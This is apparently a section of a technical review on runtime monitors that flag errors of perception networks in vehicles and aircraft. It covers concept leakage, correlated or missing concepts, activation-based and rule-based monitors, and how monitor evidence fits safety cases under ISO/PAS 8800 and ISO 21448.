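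Joint training is the worst choice for a monitor because the label helps to shape the concepts. The concepts then tend to agree with the predicted label even when it is wrong, as in one of Kronenberger and Haselhoff's traffic-sign networks, so the monitor misses the error.

The simplest remedy is to round the concept scores to 0 or 1 before passing them to h. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy back to about 50% on two datasets whose concepts contained no information about the label. The same paper combined rounding with Monte Carlo dropout, which needs many runs per image. Averaging the unrounded probabilities over those runs reintroduced the leakage.

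Costa de Araujo and colleagues combined rounding with sequential training for traffic signs. Rounding probably reduced accuracy somewhat, and it did not prevent the 57 cases in which the label was correct but the concepts were wrong. However, a monitor can still read the unrounded scores.

### Equal accuracy with different leakage

Since 2025, several groups have tried to put a number on leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define it for a concept with true value c, predicted score ĉ and class label y as

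leakage = max(0, (I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)) / H(y)).

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about the other. If the true value of "red border" removes 20% of the uncertainty about which sign it is, and the predicted score removes 50%, the leakage is 0.3. A second score measures how much more information the predicted concepts carry about one another than the true ones do.

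Their comparison of two models trained on pictures of coloured 3D shapes shows why this needs measuring. Both models got practically every concept and label right, and they differed only in λ. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, accuracy did not change for the model with λ = 0.1 but fell by 67 percentage points for the model with λ = 0.01, because the part that predicts labels had relied on information that the true values did not contain.

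Engineers with annotated images can run this replacement test on any bottleneck model. A drop in accuracy reveals leakage, but leakage can also be present without a drop. Raising λ in these experiments reduced leakage but did not remove it, and some models no longer learned the task properly when λ was about 10 or more.

Other measures are at an earlier stage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) validates its measure mainly on synthetic data. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares how well labels can be predicted from the learned scores and from the true concept values, starting with the concepts least related to the label. In its example, a model recognised the class "male" partly by storing the name of a basketball team in the score for "young".

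Leakage is worst where nobody has labelled the concepts by hand. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of two types of fictional robots, so they knew every concept's true value. They trained some models on concepts that a language model or the vision-language model CLIP had chosen or labelled. Correcting these concepts lowered the standard bottleneck model's accuracy by an average of 5 to 15 percentage points, when it should have helped. Rounding the models' own scores caused a similar drop even though it left every yes-or-no answer unchanged, which shows that the models had depended on the exact scores.

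A more selective remedy than rounding keeps graded scores but tries to remove the extra information they carry. The "minimal" bottleneck model in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a part that predicts each internal representation from its own concept, which restricts the representation to that concept. This complicates training and still requires concept labels. Mahinpei and colleagues had already tried a weaker version, removing only the correlations between representations, but they could still predict each of three digit concepts from the values reserved for the others.

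### Concepts that occur together

A concept score can also fail to measure the concept it is named after without any influence from the part of the model that predicts the label. If two concepts agree in 98% of the training images, a model that outputs the correct value of the first for both is 98% accurate on the second in those images. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) derives this formally and gives the example of "red fruit" and "circular fruit". When most red fruit in the data is round, a model can predict "circular" accurately without responding to shape.

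In 2023, Heidemann and colleagues erased the bill from photographs of birds, and the concept model still reported the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. It did so for two of these three concepts even after they erased the whole head. Margeloiu and colleagues had earlier found a similar problem using saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a score. The maps for "leg color" did not highlight the legs, whether training was joint or independent. They caution that such maps may not suit bottleneck models, so the bill-erasing experiment is stronger evidence.

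Heidemann and colleagues generated scenes of simple 3D shapes so that they could control the correlation between the shapes. They trained models on scenes in which a torus and an icosphere (a many-sided ball) always appeared together, then tested them on scenes in which the two appeared independently. Accuracy was 99.5% for the torus but 43.1% for the icosphere. A model trained on half as much data with a correlation of 0.89 also recognized the icosphere poorly, but a standard test set with the same correlation did not reveal the problem.

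The effect on a monitor depends on which concept the model has learned. Suppose a "leg" score responds to torsos instead. If the detector misses a person whose legs alone are visible below an open car door, the score stays low, and a monitor that checks for body parts with no person box around them doesn't catch the error. If the detector mistakes a coat on a stand for a pedestrian, the score is high, so a monitor that checks for body parts inside the box doesn't catch the error either, and an engineer reading the output sees "leg" where there is none.

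Road signs have the same weakness. In the German benchmark, the stop sign is the only octagonal sign and the only one with the word "stop", so a model can learn one of these concepts and report both. The two outputs then provide only one piece of evidence. Digits are a less extreme case. A model that reported a 2 whenever it found a 1 would give a 100 km/h sign the digits of a 120 km/h sign, and a check against the list of valid signs would not detect the error.

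Heidemann and colleagues tested the digits 1 and 2 by editing some images. Erasing the 1 hardly changed either digit's score, while erasing the 2 changed both. The accuracy figures suggested the opposite, because the 2 was recognised less reliably when only one of the digits was present. The researchers suspect that other correlated features were also involved. Only 18 of the 903 possible concept pairs had enough images for this accuracy comparison.

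They tried two remedies on the 3D shapes:

- Giving more weight in training to images with only one of the two concepts raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94. This requires such images to exist, and for "octagonal" and "stop" the benchmark has none.
- Training a separate network for each concept stopped the damage from spreading to other concepts. When cubes and cones always appeared together, accuracy on the unrelated cylinder had fallen to 80.7%, and separate networks restored it to about 99%. The cube itself stayed at 45%. With 43 concepts, this means running 43 networks, which Heidemann and colleagues consider a limit for real-time use.

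Better data can solve more of the problem. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) found that bottleneck models attach concepts to the right image features if the labels are accurate and the concepts do not always occur together. The drawback is that someone must collect or generate images of unusual combinations, such as legs without a visible torso. The labels for Schwalbe and colleagues' body-part probes also marked where each part was, which makes it harder for a leg probe to succeed by responding to a torso elsewhere in the image.

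*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adjusts probes on a trained network so that the directions of correlated concepts are closer to orthogonal, without retraining the network. Its tests include adding single concepts to images, but not flagging a detector's errors.

### Lists that leave out the decisive feature

Even if every score measures the concept it is named after, the list of concepts may lack the feature that matters. A rider on an electric scooter has a head, a torso, arms and legs. A network that reports these parts and the label "pedestrian" gives a readable and accurate list but omits the scooter, which is the reason to expect a higher speed. Because the concepts are consistent with the label, a monitor that compares them raises no alarm.

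Skirzyński and colleagues measured the effect of such a gap. Their robots had ten kinds of foot, but only six appeared in training and on the concept list. At test time, 40% of the robots had one of the other four, and the model marked every listed kind of foot as absent. With all listed concepts corrected to their true values, the model labelled 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. When the list instead had a single concept for pointed or flat feet, the figures were 91% and 93%.

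A simple rule could have helped here, because every robot has feet. By these figures, an alarm raised whenever no listed foot is present would catch about two thirds of the wrong labels, with a precision of 23% against a base rate of 14%. The researchers did not test such a monitor. No comparable rule exists for the scooter, because most pedestrians do not have a scooter.

An incomplete list of concepts also encourages leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues defined a label by whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but gave the model concepts for only two of them. A model given only the true values of those two concepts could be right at most 75% of the time, because the third number decides the label in half the cases. The jointly trained bottleneck model exceeded 90% because its scores for the two concepts also encoded information about the third number. Adding an unnamed value to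 the bottleneck did not solve this, because that value did not consistently represent the missing concept.

Parisini and colleagues recommend testing the list of concepts before training any image model. An engineer trains a classifier on the true concept labels alone, and if even a flexible classifier falls short, the list is incomplete. On a set of skin images, 18 attributes were enough to tell benign from malignant lesions with an accuracy of 99.9%, but ten of them gave only 84.0%. The test takes little work once the labels exist, but it detects only gaps that affect the labels in the dataset. If annotators have labelled scooter riders as pedestrians, the test will not show that "scooter" is missing.

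Researchers disagree about what to do when the concept list remains incomplete. Parisini and colleagues advise against using a concept-based model, at least with the available data. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is then necessary and can be harmless if the extra information stays separate from the named concepts. The evidence comes from bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. An independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a model with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3%, and its concept scores were almost as good. Its training penalised wrong labels predicted with all named concepts set to their true values, so the model still responded properly to corrections.

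This is a good argument for accuracy, but a monitor that reads only the 22 names cannot check the other 500 values. Espinosa Zarlenga also does not address the concern that leaked information may be a shortcut, such as a typical background, that fails in new surroundings. The robot results give some support to this concern. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three designs that pass on information beyond the named concepts. With the incomplete list, none of them outperformed an ordinary network, even after perfect corrections. In one design, the internal values contained the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but in a form that a model trained on familiar feet could not use reliably.

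Unnamed values may help a monitor because they allow the label to contradict the named concepts, which is impossible in a strict bottleneck with rounded scores. None of these studies measured how many errors such contradictions would expose.

The more direct remedy is a longer list. Each new concept needs labels for the whole dataset, and each is another possible source of false alarms. If every concept is wrong in a share ε of images and the errors are independent, the share of images with at least one wrong concept is

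1 − (1 − ε)^m

for m concepts. At an error rate of 1%, this gives 35% for 43 concepts and 58% for 86. Skirzyński and colleagues observed the same effect in a second benchmark, in which models checked completed Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. Lower image resolution made each concept only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

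A single concept can also be useless even when average accuracy is high. The robot models recognised most body parts but did no better than chance on whether a robot had knees. A monitor rule that relied on the knee concept would raise false alarms on many correctly labelled robots, so engineers need to check each concept's accuracy before writing a rule that uses it.

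## Monitors without named concepts: object tracks, activation statistics and runway detection

Named concepts need labels, and a concept score may not measure the concept it is named after. Some recent monitors use other signals, such as the objects a detector reports over time, statistics of its internal activations or, for aircraft, flight data and simple image properties. Their results help to judge the benefits and drawbacks of named concepts.

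### A formal rule for nearby pedestrians

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents FAME, a framework that turns written safety requirements into small monitoring programs. Engineers write each requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating how measured values may change over time. A code generator then produces a program that checks the detector's output in every frame without needing access to the detector's inner layers.

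The rule they tested covers pedestrians within 30 metres in a cone ahead of the car. While a pedestrian is in the cone, the detector must report them with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. To check such a rule, the program stores whether the detector met the confidence threshold in each recent frame and raises an alarm when it did so in fewer than 90% of them. In a window of 20 frames, a third failed frame triggers the alarm.

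Yang and Wang ran the detector YOLOv4 in CARLA, a driving simulator. In 100 ordinary runs with clear visibility, the monitor raised no false alarms. Another 100 runs added rain, fog, low sun or street furniture that partly hid a pedestrian. The detector broke the requirement without warning in 31 of these runs, and the monitor raised an alarm in 29 of those 31 (93.5%). In one of the 29, glare made the detector lose a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor raised an alarm because a person it had been tracking disappeared from the output without leaving the cone.

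In the two runs that the monitor missed, the detector confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. This error did not violate the rule, which applies only to objects that the detector labels as pedestrians. Yang and Wang see a gap in the specification and propose another rule, that a true pedestrian must never be labelled as a statue. A simulator can check that rule, but a car can't, because the check requires each object's true label. A check for body parts would probably fail as well, since statues have heads and arms. A rule that flags any moving "statue" might work, but it would miss a pedestrian who is standing still.

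The same gap would have made the rule useless in Tempe, where the software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian. The rule also does not cover anyone the detector misses from the start, because the monitor then has nobody to track.

The detection rate of 93.5% does not measure how many dangerous errors the rule covers, because Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure when the detector's output broke the same rule that the monitor checks. A correctly programmed monitor should therefore catch nearly all such failures and raise few false alarms. The two exceptions probably arose because the count used the simulator's true labels, while the monitor had only the detector's. The counted failures also include mild cases. In one run, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian and the confidence dropped from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames, but the detector never lost the person entirely.

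Yang and Wang calculate that their 100 runs without a false alarm are still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. They don't report how many false alarms occurred in the 69 difficult runs in which the detector met the requirement.

FAME's alarms are readable even though the monitor uses no visual concepts. Each alarm includes the broken rule in plain English, the values that broke it and the margin. An engineer can learn, for example, that the detector lost a pedestrian at close range, but has to look at the image to find out why. The check takes less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time.

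Rules like this need quantities such as distance, which a single camera does not measure directly. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, estimate such quantities from images. For each basic condition that the rules may use, their monitor predicts the margin by which the condition holds or fails. A fixed program combines these margins according to the rule, so engineers can write a new rule from the same conditions without retraining anything. A single calibration gives a statistical error bound for all these rules at once. On a simulated pedestrian crossing, the bounds for rules that cover a long time were up to four times tighter than those of an alternative design, but the bounds for rules that cover a short time were looser. The monitor's intermediate representation is interpretable because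 each margin belongs to a named condition, but it describes the situation rather than the parts of an object.

### Activation statistics over several frames

The monitor in *TRIM* works with numbers that have no human meaning. It runs beside CenterPoint, a detector that finds road users in lidar data, and estimates whether the detector has missed any of them. The best version works as follows:

1. The program reads the activations of two early blocks of the detector, which have 384 channels in total. A channel is the grid of values that one learned filter produces.
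2. For each channel, it computes five statistics: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. This gives 1,920 numbers per frame.
3. A small network reads the numbers for the current frame and the three before it, which together span 1.5 seconds, and outputs the probability of a miss.

The researchers trained this small network on labelled frames from nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes. A frame counts as an error if the detector misses at least one road user in a strip 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. A road user counts as detected if the reported position is within 3 metres of the true one. The test set had 6,019 frames from 150 other scenes, and 918 of these frames were errors, a base rate of 15.25%.

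| Signal | AUROC | Correct frames rejected at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's highest confidence score | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Distance to similar training frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| Activation statistics, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| Activation statistics, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

The confidence score did worse than guessing. The researchers think this is probably because frames with errors tend to contain more objects, which makes it more likely that at least one gets a high score. Inverting the score would give an AUROC of 0.564, so some of the signal may come from the number of objects in the scene. A count of reported objects would be an interpretable way to measure this, but the researchers did not include one among their baselines.

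Adding the three earlier frames raised the AUROC slightly, by 0.018. The two versions differ only in the number of frames, so the gain comes from the extra frames. The reported spread of 0.003 reflects random differences in training, not the choice of scenes. The researchers also compared seven combinations of layers on the test set and highlighted the best one, which slightly overstates the result. With all three layers they recorded, the AUROC rose from 0.679 to 0.692.

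The false alarms are a bigger problem. These precision figures follow from the published rates:

| Monitor recall | Correct frames rejected | Monitor precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |
| 100% (constant alarm) | 100% | 15% |

At 95% recall, the monitor would catch 872 of the 918 errors and raise about 3,870 false alarms. The researchers therefore recommend it as a supplementary signal rather than a standalone alarm.

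They also trained versions to predict misses in later frames, an early warning that would be valuable given how little time the Tempe car had. With all three layers, the AUROC was 0.697 for half a second ahead and 0.687 for 1.5 seconds ahead, compared with 0.692 for the current frame. The researchers acknowledge that persistent errors may explain part of this result. A detector that misses a parked van now will often still miss it half a second later.

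An engineer cannot tell from this monitor's alarm which object is missing, where it is or what caused the miss. But nobody has to define or label concepts, because training needs only the object labels already in the dataset. The small network takes 0.159 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to read and summarise the activations.

### Three kinds of monitor for runway detection

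Dario and colleagues propose a scheme that sorts monitors by which of the three boundaries described earlier they check.

- An ODD monitor checks whether the system is within its operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed it. It typically applies fixed rules to sensor data.
- An OOD monitor checks whether the input is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Dario and colleagues reserve this term for monitors that read only the input or data recorded with it.
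- An OMS monitor looks for inputs outside the model's scope, on which the model fails. It reads the model's activations or outputs.

The restriction on OOD monitors changes the label of many published methods. Unusual activations can mean that the image is unusual or that the network processed an ordinary image incorrectly, and a monitor that reads activations can't distinguish the two. Dario and colleagues therefore count all such monitors as OMS monitors, whatever their developers call them. By this definition, FAME, the activation monitor for lidar, and the body-part probes of Schwalbe and colleagues are all OMS monitors. The classification doesn't depend on whether a monitor's values are readable, since each kind of monitor can use named or unnamed values.

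Dario and colleagues built one monitor of each kind for a detector that finds runways in images from landing aircraft. The ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within set ranges, for example at most 3 nautical miles from the runway and at most 4 degrees to either side. The OOD monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges, and raises an alarm if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. The OMS monitor records the values in the network's last layer for correct detections during training, sorts them into groups and stores the range of values in each group. It raises an alarm when a new detection falls outside every stored range.

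The detector was a small version of YOLOv5. The researchers trained it on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. A reported box counted as correct if its intersection over union with the true box was at least 0.7, which is stricter than the usual 0.5. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. The table converts the published safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost into recall and precision.

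| Monitor | Monitor recall | Monitor precision | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD (flight position) | 23% | 22% | 20% |
| OOD (image properties) | 20% | 21% | 19% |
| OMS (last-layer values) | 20% | 38% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 24% | 39% |
| Constant alarm | 100% | 20% | 100% |

Only the OMS monitor clearly beat random alarms on these images. The precision of the other two was within about two percentage points of the base rate, so they caught errors at about the rate expected from rejecting a fifth of the images at random. This is not entirely a failure for the ODD monitor, because its task is to reject images outside the conditions the detector was designed for, even when the detector is right.

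Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the combined safety gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains. However, unrelated alarms would also produce this result. If each monitor caught its share of the errors independently, the three together would catch 51%, slightly more than the 48% observed. The researchers consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

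A simple, readable rule that raises an alarm whenever the detector reports no runway might have done as well. Every test image shows exactly one runway, so an empty output must be wrong. The detector's published precision (86.9%) and recall (78.1%) imply about 484 missed runways and 260 wrong boxes. Even if each wrong box was in a different image with a missed runway, 224 images would have had no box. The rule would have caught these, about half of all errors, with no false alarms. The count is approximate, because 484 missed runways would make 21.9% of the images wrong, slightly more than the reported 20.2%. The OMS monitor caught only about 88 errors, so it evidently missed most empty outputs, probably because it checks only reported boxes.

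In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted the test images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths. The OOD monitor caught every error in six of the fifteen conditions, but only because it rejected all or nearly all of the images. In the strongest fog, the detector was wrong on 29% of the images and the monitor rejected 95% of them. With medium frosted-glass blur, the monitor caught 16% of the errors while rejecting 19% of the images. It can therefore do its intended job of separating many corrupted images from clear ones, but among images with the same corruption it barely separates the images the detector got wrong from those it got right. The OMS monitor did badly on noise. At the strongest level, the detector was wrong on 82% of the images and the monitor caught only 6% of these errors.

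### Rates that can't be compared

These studies cannot be ranked against each other because they count different errors over different units. FAME's 93.5% is measured over whole runs, in which any of many frames can set off the alarm. The errors it counts are breaches of the rule that the monitor itself checks. The lidar study counts single frames with a missed road user, and the landing study counts images with a missed, wrong or badly placed runway.

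The two most comparable methods from separate studies are the body-part rule of Schwalbe and colleagues and the monitor of Zimmermann and colleagues, which compares activations from two networks without linking them to named concepts. Both look for people the detector missed, apparently in the same COCO photographs. The body-part rule had an AUROC of 0.63 or 0.70, depending on the detector, and the activation monitor had 0.93. But the studies used different detectors and definitions of an error, and Zimmermann and colleagues trained their monitor on tens of thousands of images marked with the detector's misses, while the body-part rule used no such examples.

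Training on the detector's errors may matter more than readability. When tested on the same errors, the three activation monitors that Zimmermann and colleagues trained without examples of misses reached an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.54, hardly better than guessing. The part-based monitor of Keser and colleagues also improved greatly after training on the detector's false positives. Training on errors is not enough, though. Zimmermann and colleagues trained another monitor on the same labels but gave it only the general-purpose network's output. The detector found 69.1% of the people in the images this monitor accepted, compared with 84.5% for the full monitor and 64.3% without a monitor.

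### Body parts against a second person detector

A fair test would run a readable and an opaque monitor on the same errors of the same detector. Salvi and colleagues did this with their condition monitor, but it caught too few errors for an informative comparison. *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a fair test, with two monitors for one person detector. One monitor used a second, independently trained person detector and raised an alarm when the two detectors disagreed. The other detected eight body parts, such as head, torso and lower leg. It raised an alarm for a missed person when a part lay largely outside every person box, and for a ghost detection when a person box contained no part.

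The test set consisted of 11,691 COCO images with people above a minimum size. The main detector missed at least one person in 28% to 33% of them, depending on its design. The table shows how well the monitors identified these images.

| Main detector | Recall, second person detector | Recall, body parts | Precision, second person detector | Precision, body parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 10% | 44% | 87% | 77% |
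| YOLOX | 20% | 40% | 85% | 85% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 3% | 42% | 87% | 79% |

The readable body-part monitor caught far more of the missed people than the second person detector did. Part of the gap comes from the settings, because the body-part monitor raised more alarms. With FCOS, it flagged 2,193 images and the second detector flagged only 428. A lower confidence threshold would have made the second detector report more people and catch more errors, but the researchers compared only one setting for each. The YOLOX result is the most convincing because the body-part monitor had twice the recall at the same precision. On another dataset, Pascal VOC, the body-part monitor again had higher recall with all three detectors.

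The result was less favourable for ghosts. The body-part monitor caught 9% to 21% of the COCO images with a ghost, and the second person detector caught 19% to 37%, although a larger share of the body-part monitor's alarms were correct. Schwaiger and colleagues consider both monitors poorly suited to detecting ghosts.

It is unclear whether the names themselves explain the difference in results for missed people. Two detectors with the same design, trained on the same images for the same task, probably tend to miss the same people. The part detector learned a different task, and a network trained on another task without named parts might have helped as much. The second person detector is also fairly transparent, because an engineer can see where it reports a person whom the first one missed.

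Schwaiger and colleagues also trained a single detector on people and body parts together, which reduced the number of COCO images with a ghost by 36–46% but hardly changed the number with a missed person. Checking this detector's person boxes against the body parts it detected caught 45–52% of the images with missed people. These rates are not directly comparable with those in the table because they cover a different detector's errors, but they suggest that the monitor may not need a separate network.

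### Named attributes and confidence in classifiers

In the traffic-sign experiments of Karimi and colleagues, the readable check caught 62% of the errors on average, while a second network caught about 81%. The readable check needed much less computation, though, because its extra outputs increased the number of multiplications by only 0.007%. Without counts of false alarms, it is unknown which check would catch more errors at the same number of false alarms.

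In *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025) compared confidence scores based on named attributes with ordinary confidence scores for the vision-language model CLIP. Each class has a list of K attributes, such as "humps on back" for a camel. The program selects the K attributes, from all classes, that best fit the image. In the simpler of two versions, the confidence is the share of these that belong to the predicted class. If six of the top ten describe a car and four a truck, the confidence in "car" is 0.6.

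The attribute ranking improved error detection modestly over CLIP's ordinary confidence. With a threshold that rejects 5% of correct labels, it caught 31% of the errors on ImageNet, compared with 27% for CLIP's confidence. On satellite images, a version that gives more weight to higher ranks caught 29%, compared with 20% for CLIP's confidence. Using the attributes also changed the labels and raised accuracy on the satellite images from 41% to 50%, so the two methods were not tested on the same errors. A fairer comparison on ImageNet is with a method that averages the same kind of attribute scores and has almost the same accuracy. That method caught 29% of the errors, about two percentage points less than the ranking.

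The attributes can also help an engineer understand an error. CLIP misclassified one image of a ship as a car because it contained a road, and the top attributes included "four wheels" and "cargo area", which belong to different classes. *DECIDER* (2024) instead explains an error by adjusting the influence of each attribute in a second model until that model reproduces the classifier's wrong answer. For a cat labelled as a dog, this reduced the influence of "thin whiskers", which suggests that the classifier gave too little weight to the whiskers.

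None of these studies isolates the effect of readability on detection. To do so, researchers would have to train two monitors on the same errors of the same detector, one using all the activations of a layer and the other using concept scores computed from those activations, and compare their recall at the same share of rejected correct outputs. The concept scores can't contain more information about the errors than the activations do, so with unlimited training data the monitor trained on activations should do at least as well. But a good detector rarely makes errors, and a monitor that has to learn from a few hundred examples may do better with ten meaningful scores than with thousands of raw values.

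## What an alarm contributes to the safety case of a vehicle

Recall and precision describe how a monitor performed on one set of tests. To put a vehicle with that monitor on the road, a manufacturer also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe in a stated context. The monitor supports only part of this argument, and how much depends on which of the detector's errors it shares, how many failures engineers have tested it on, and what the vehicle does after an alarm.

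### Burton and Herd's argument for a learned function

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) sets out a general safety argument for a function that a network has learned, such as pedestrian recognition. The main claim is that the learned system meets its safety requirements in a defined context. That context includes assumptions about the surroundings, such as which kinds of object occur, and about the rest of the vehicle, such as the quality of the sensor data. A separate argument covers hardware faults and programming errors.

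A network will always make some errors, so Burton and Herd define acceptable safety as a probability. Let A(i) mean that an input i satisfies the assumptions, and G(i, M(i)) that the network's output M(i) meets the requirements. The system is acceptably safe if

P(G(i, M(i)) | A(i)) ≥ AC,

where AC is the acceptance criterion. The probability weights each input by how often it occurs on the road. Nobody knows these frequencies exactly, so engineers estimate the failure rate from test samples. The difference between the estimated and the actual failure rate is what Burton and Herd call the assurance gap.

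Five claims support the main one:

- G2: engineers have dealt with insufficiencies of the specification.
- G3: the training and test data are good enough.
- G4: the design deals with performance insufficiencies.
- G5: tests show that the trained model meets the requirements.
- G6: insufficiencies that emerge during operation are detected and mitigated.

A runtime monitor can serve as evidence for G4 when it addresses weaknesses that engineers know about before release, and for G6 when it addresses those they discover later. For G4, Burton and Herd ask for an evaluation of which types of remaining error a measure mitigates, and what proportion of them. G6 also needs procedures for recording data, restricting or halting the vehicle's use, and updating the model without making other properties unacceptably worse.

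Burton and Herd then examine how far such evidence can be trusted, using the example of monitors for unfamiliar input in pedestrian recognition. There is no complete definition of what a pedestrian looks like, so unfamiliar inputs are hard to define. They are also rare, which makes the monitor's effectiveness hard to measure. It is uncertain how much these inputs contribute to the overall failure rate, and experiments by Guérin and colleagues support this doubt. One remedy Burton and Herd suggest is to require the detection of all obstacles, human or not. A monitor that looks for arms and legs would then cover only part of the task.

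### Concept rules as evidence

Costa de Araujo and colleagues built their safety argument for a traffic-sign classifier on this structure. They offer their rules about colours, shapes and symbols as evidence for G4 and G6. For G2, they argue that concepts can specify each sign more fully than a class name can.

For G5, they add four requirements to the usual ones for recall and precision. On images of roadwork signs, the model must recognise each of the concepts "white", "red border", "triangular" and "construction site" with a recall above a chosen threshold. An assessor can then see which part of the sign the model has trouble recognising. However, meeting each threshold separately doesn't ensure that the model recognises all four concepts in the same image equally often. If each has a recall of 99%, all four might be right together in only 96% of the images, and missing "construction site"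 alone is enough for the model to mistake a roadwork sign for a yield sign.

The same rules are cited under both G4 and G6, but their contribution to each is incomplete by Burton and Herd's own standard because it does not include the proportion of errors that the rules catch.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 require

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 21448 and the ISO 26262 series to AI in road vehicles. It covers AI used "as a safety mechanism" as well as AI that performs the function itself, so a monitor that is a trained network is in scope if it has safety requirements to meet. The document gives principles for building a safety argument for each project. ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because applications differ and the technology changes quickly.

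*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through an example for the British standards body BSI and lists several of the specification's requirements. Developers must take sufficient measures to reduce the risk from the AI components' errors and argue that these measures are effective. They must also report any part of the input space in which the system does not meet its safety requirements, so that the rest of the vehicle can compensate. None of the listed requirements sets a minimum recall for a monitor.

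One clause of ISO/PAS 8800 covers measures during operation after release, including technical safety measures, field data collection, retraining and reapproval, and periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument. According to ISO, ISO 21448 also treats activities during operation as necessary to achieve and maintain safety. Its clause 13 covers topics for observation and a process for evaluating and resolving safety issues. In October 2025 ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision, and in February 2026 it did the same for ISO/PAS 8800.

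A runtime monitor has a fraction of a second to affect one car, while in field monitoring a manufacturer looks for patterns across a fleet over months, which can lead to a new software version. Recorded alarms are useful for both, but they come only from errors that the runtime monitor detected. To find coherent errors, the manufacturer also has to examine crashes, complaints and a random sample of drives without alarms.

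The safety case also helps determine what to monitor. The University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation*, guidance on robots and autonomous systems, recommends checking any assumption that safety depends on and that could stop being true, such as the assumption that a camera has the minimum light it needs. A monitor of weather and light can check such assumptions even if it predicts individual errors badly, as long as it recognises the conditions reliably.

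### Errors that the detector and monitor share

Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100, and the monitor fails to flag 1 in 10 of those. Then 1 pedestrian in 1,000 is neither detected nor flagged. If the monitor instead fails to flag half of the undetected pedestrians because it uses the same internal activations as the detector, the rate rises to 1 in 200. In general, the rate is b·(1 − r), where b is the detector's miss rate and r is the monitor's recall on the pedestrians the detector missed.

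A test on all pedestrians would barely reveal that a monitor performs worse on those the detector misses. Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians, and a body-part monitor overlooks 10% of all pedestrians but 50% of those the detector misses. The monitor then overlooks 9.6% of the pedestrians the detector finds, close to the overall 10% because they make up 99% of the total. An engineer who multiplied the two overall miss rates would estimate that 1 in 1,000 pedestrians is missed by both, when the true figure is 1 in 200.

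Separate networks can also share errors, which may partly explain why the second network Schwaiger and colleagues used to detect people caught so few of the first one's misses. Using different sensors, training data or tasks makes shared errors less likely but does not rule them out. Heavy fog, for example, can impair both a camera and a lidar. The safety case therefore needs the monitor's recall on the detector's actual failures, measured in conditions where both may perform poorly.

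### How many failures a test needs

In simulation, FAME missed 2 of the 31 failures it was meant to catch, or 6.5%. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 1% to 21%. If a monitor with a miss rate in this range checked a detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 100, the rate of pedestrians missed without an alarm could be between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 480.

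A claim that the miss rate is below 1% takes far more data. A monitor with a true miss rate of exactly 1% would catch n failures in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. This drops below 5% at n = 299, so engineers need about 300 failures without a miss. If the monitor misses one, they need about 470 in total. The table gives the number of failures required for three such claims, and roughly how many pedestrians the detector would have to encounter to produce that many failures.

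| Claim about the monitor's miss rate | Failures caught in a row | Pedestrians, if the detector misses 1 in 100 | Pedestrians, if the detector misses 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 29,900 | 299,000 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 299,500 | 2,995,000 |

A better detector makes the monitor harder to test, because the detector produces fewer failures. The failures also have to be separate events. If the same glare hides the same pedestrian in twelve consecutive frames, that is one failure, and counting it as twelve would make the calculation far too optimistic. If engineers change the monitor after it misses a failure, they have to start the count again with new failures.

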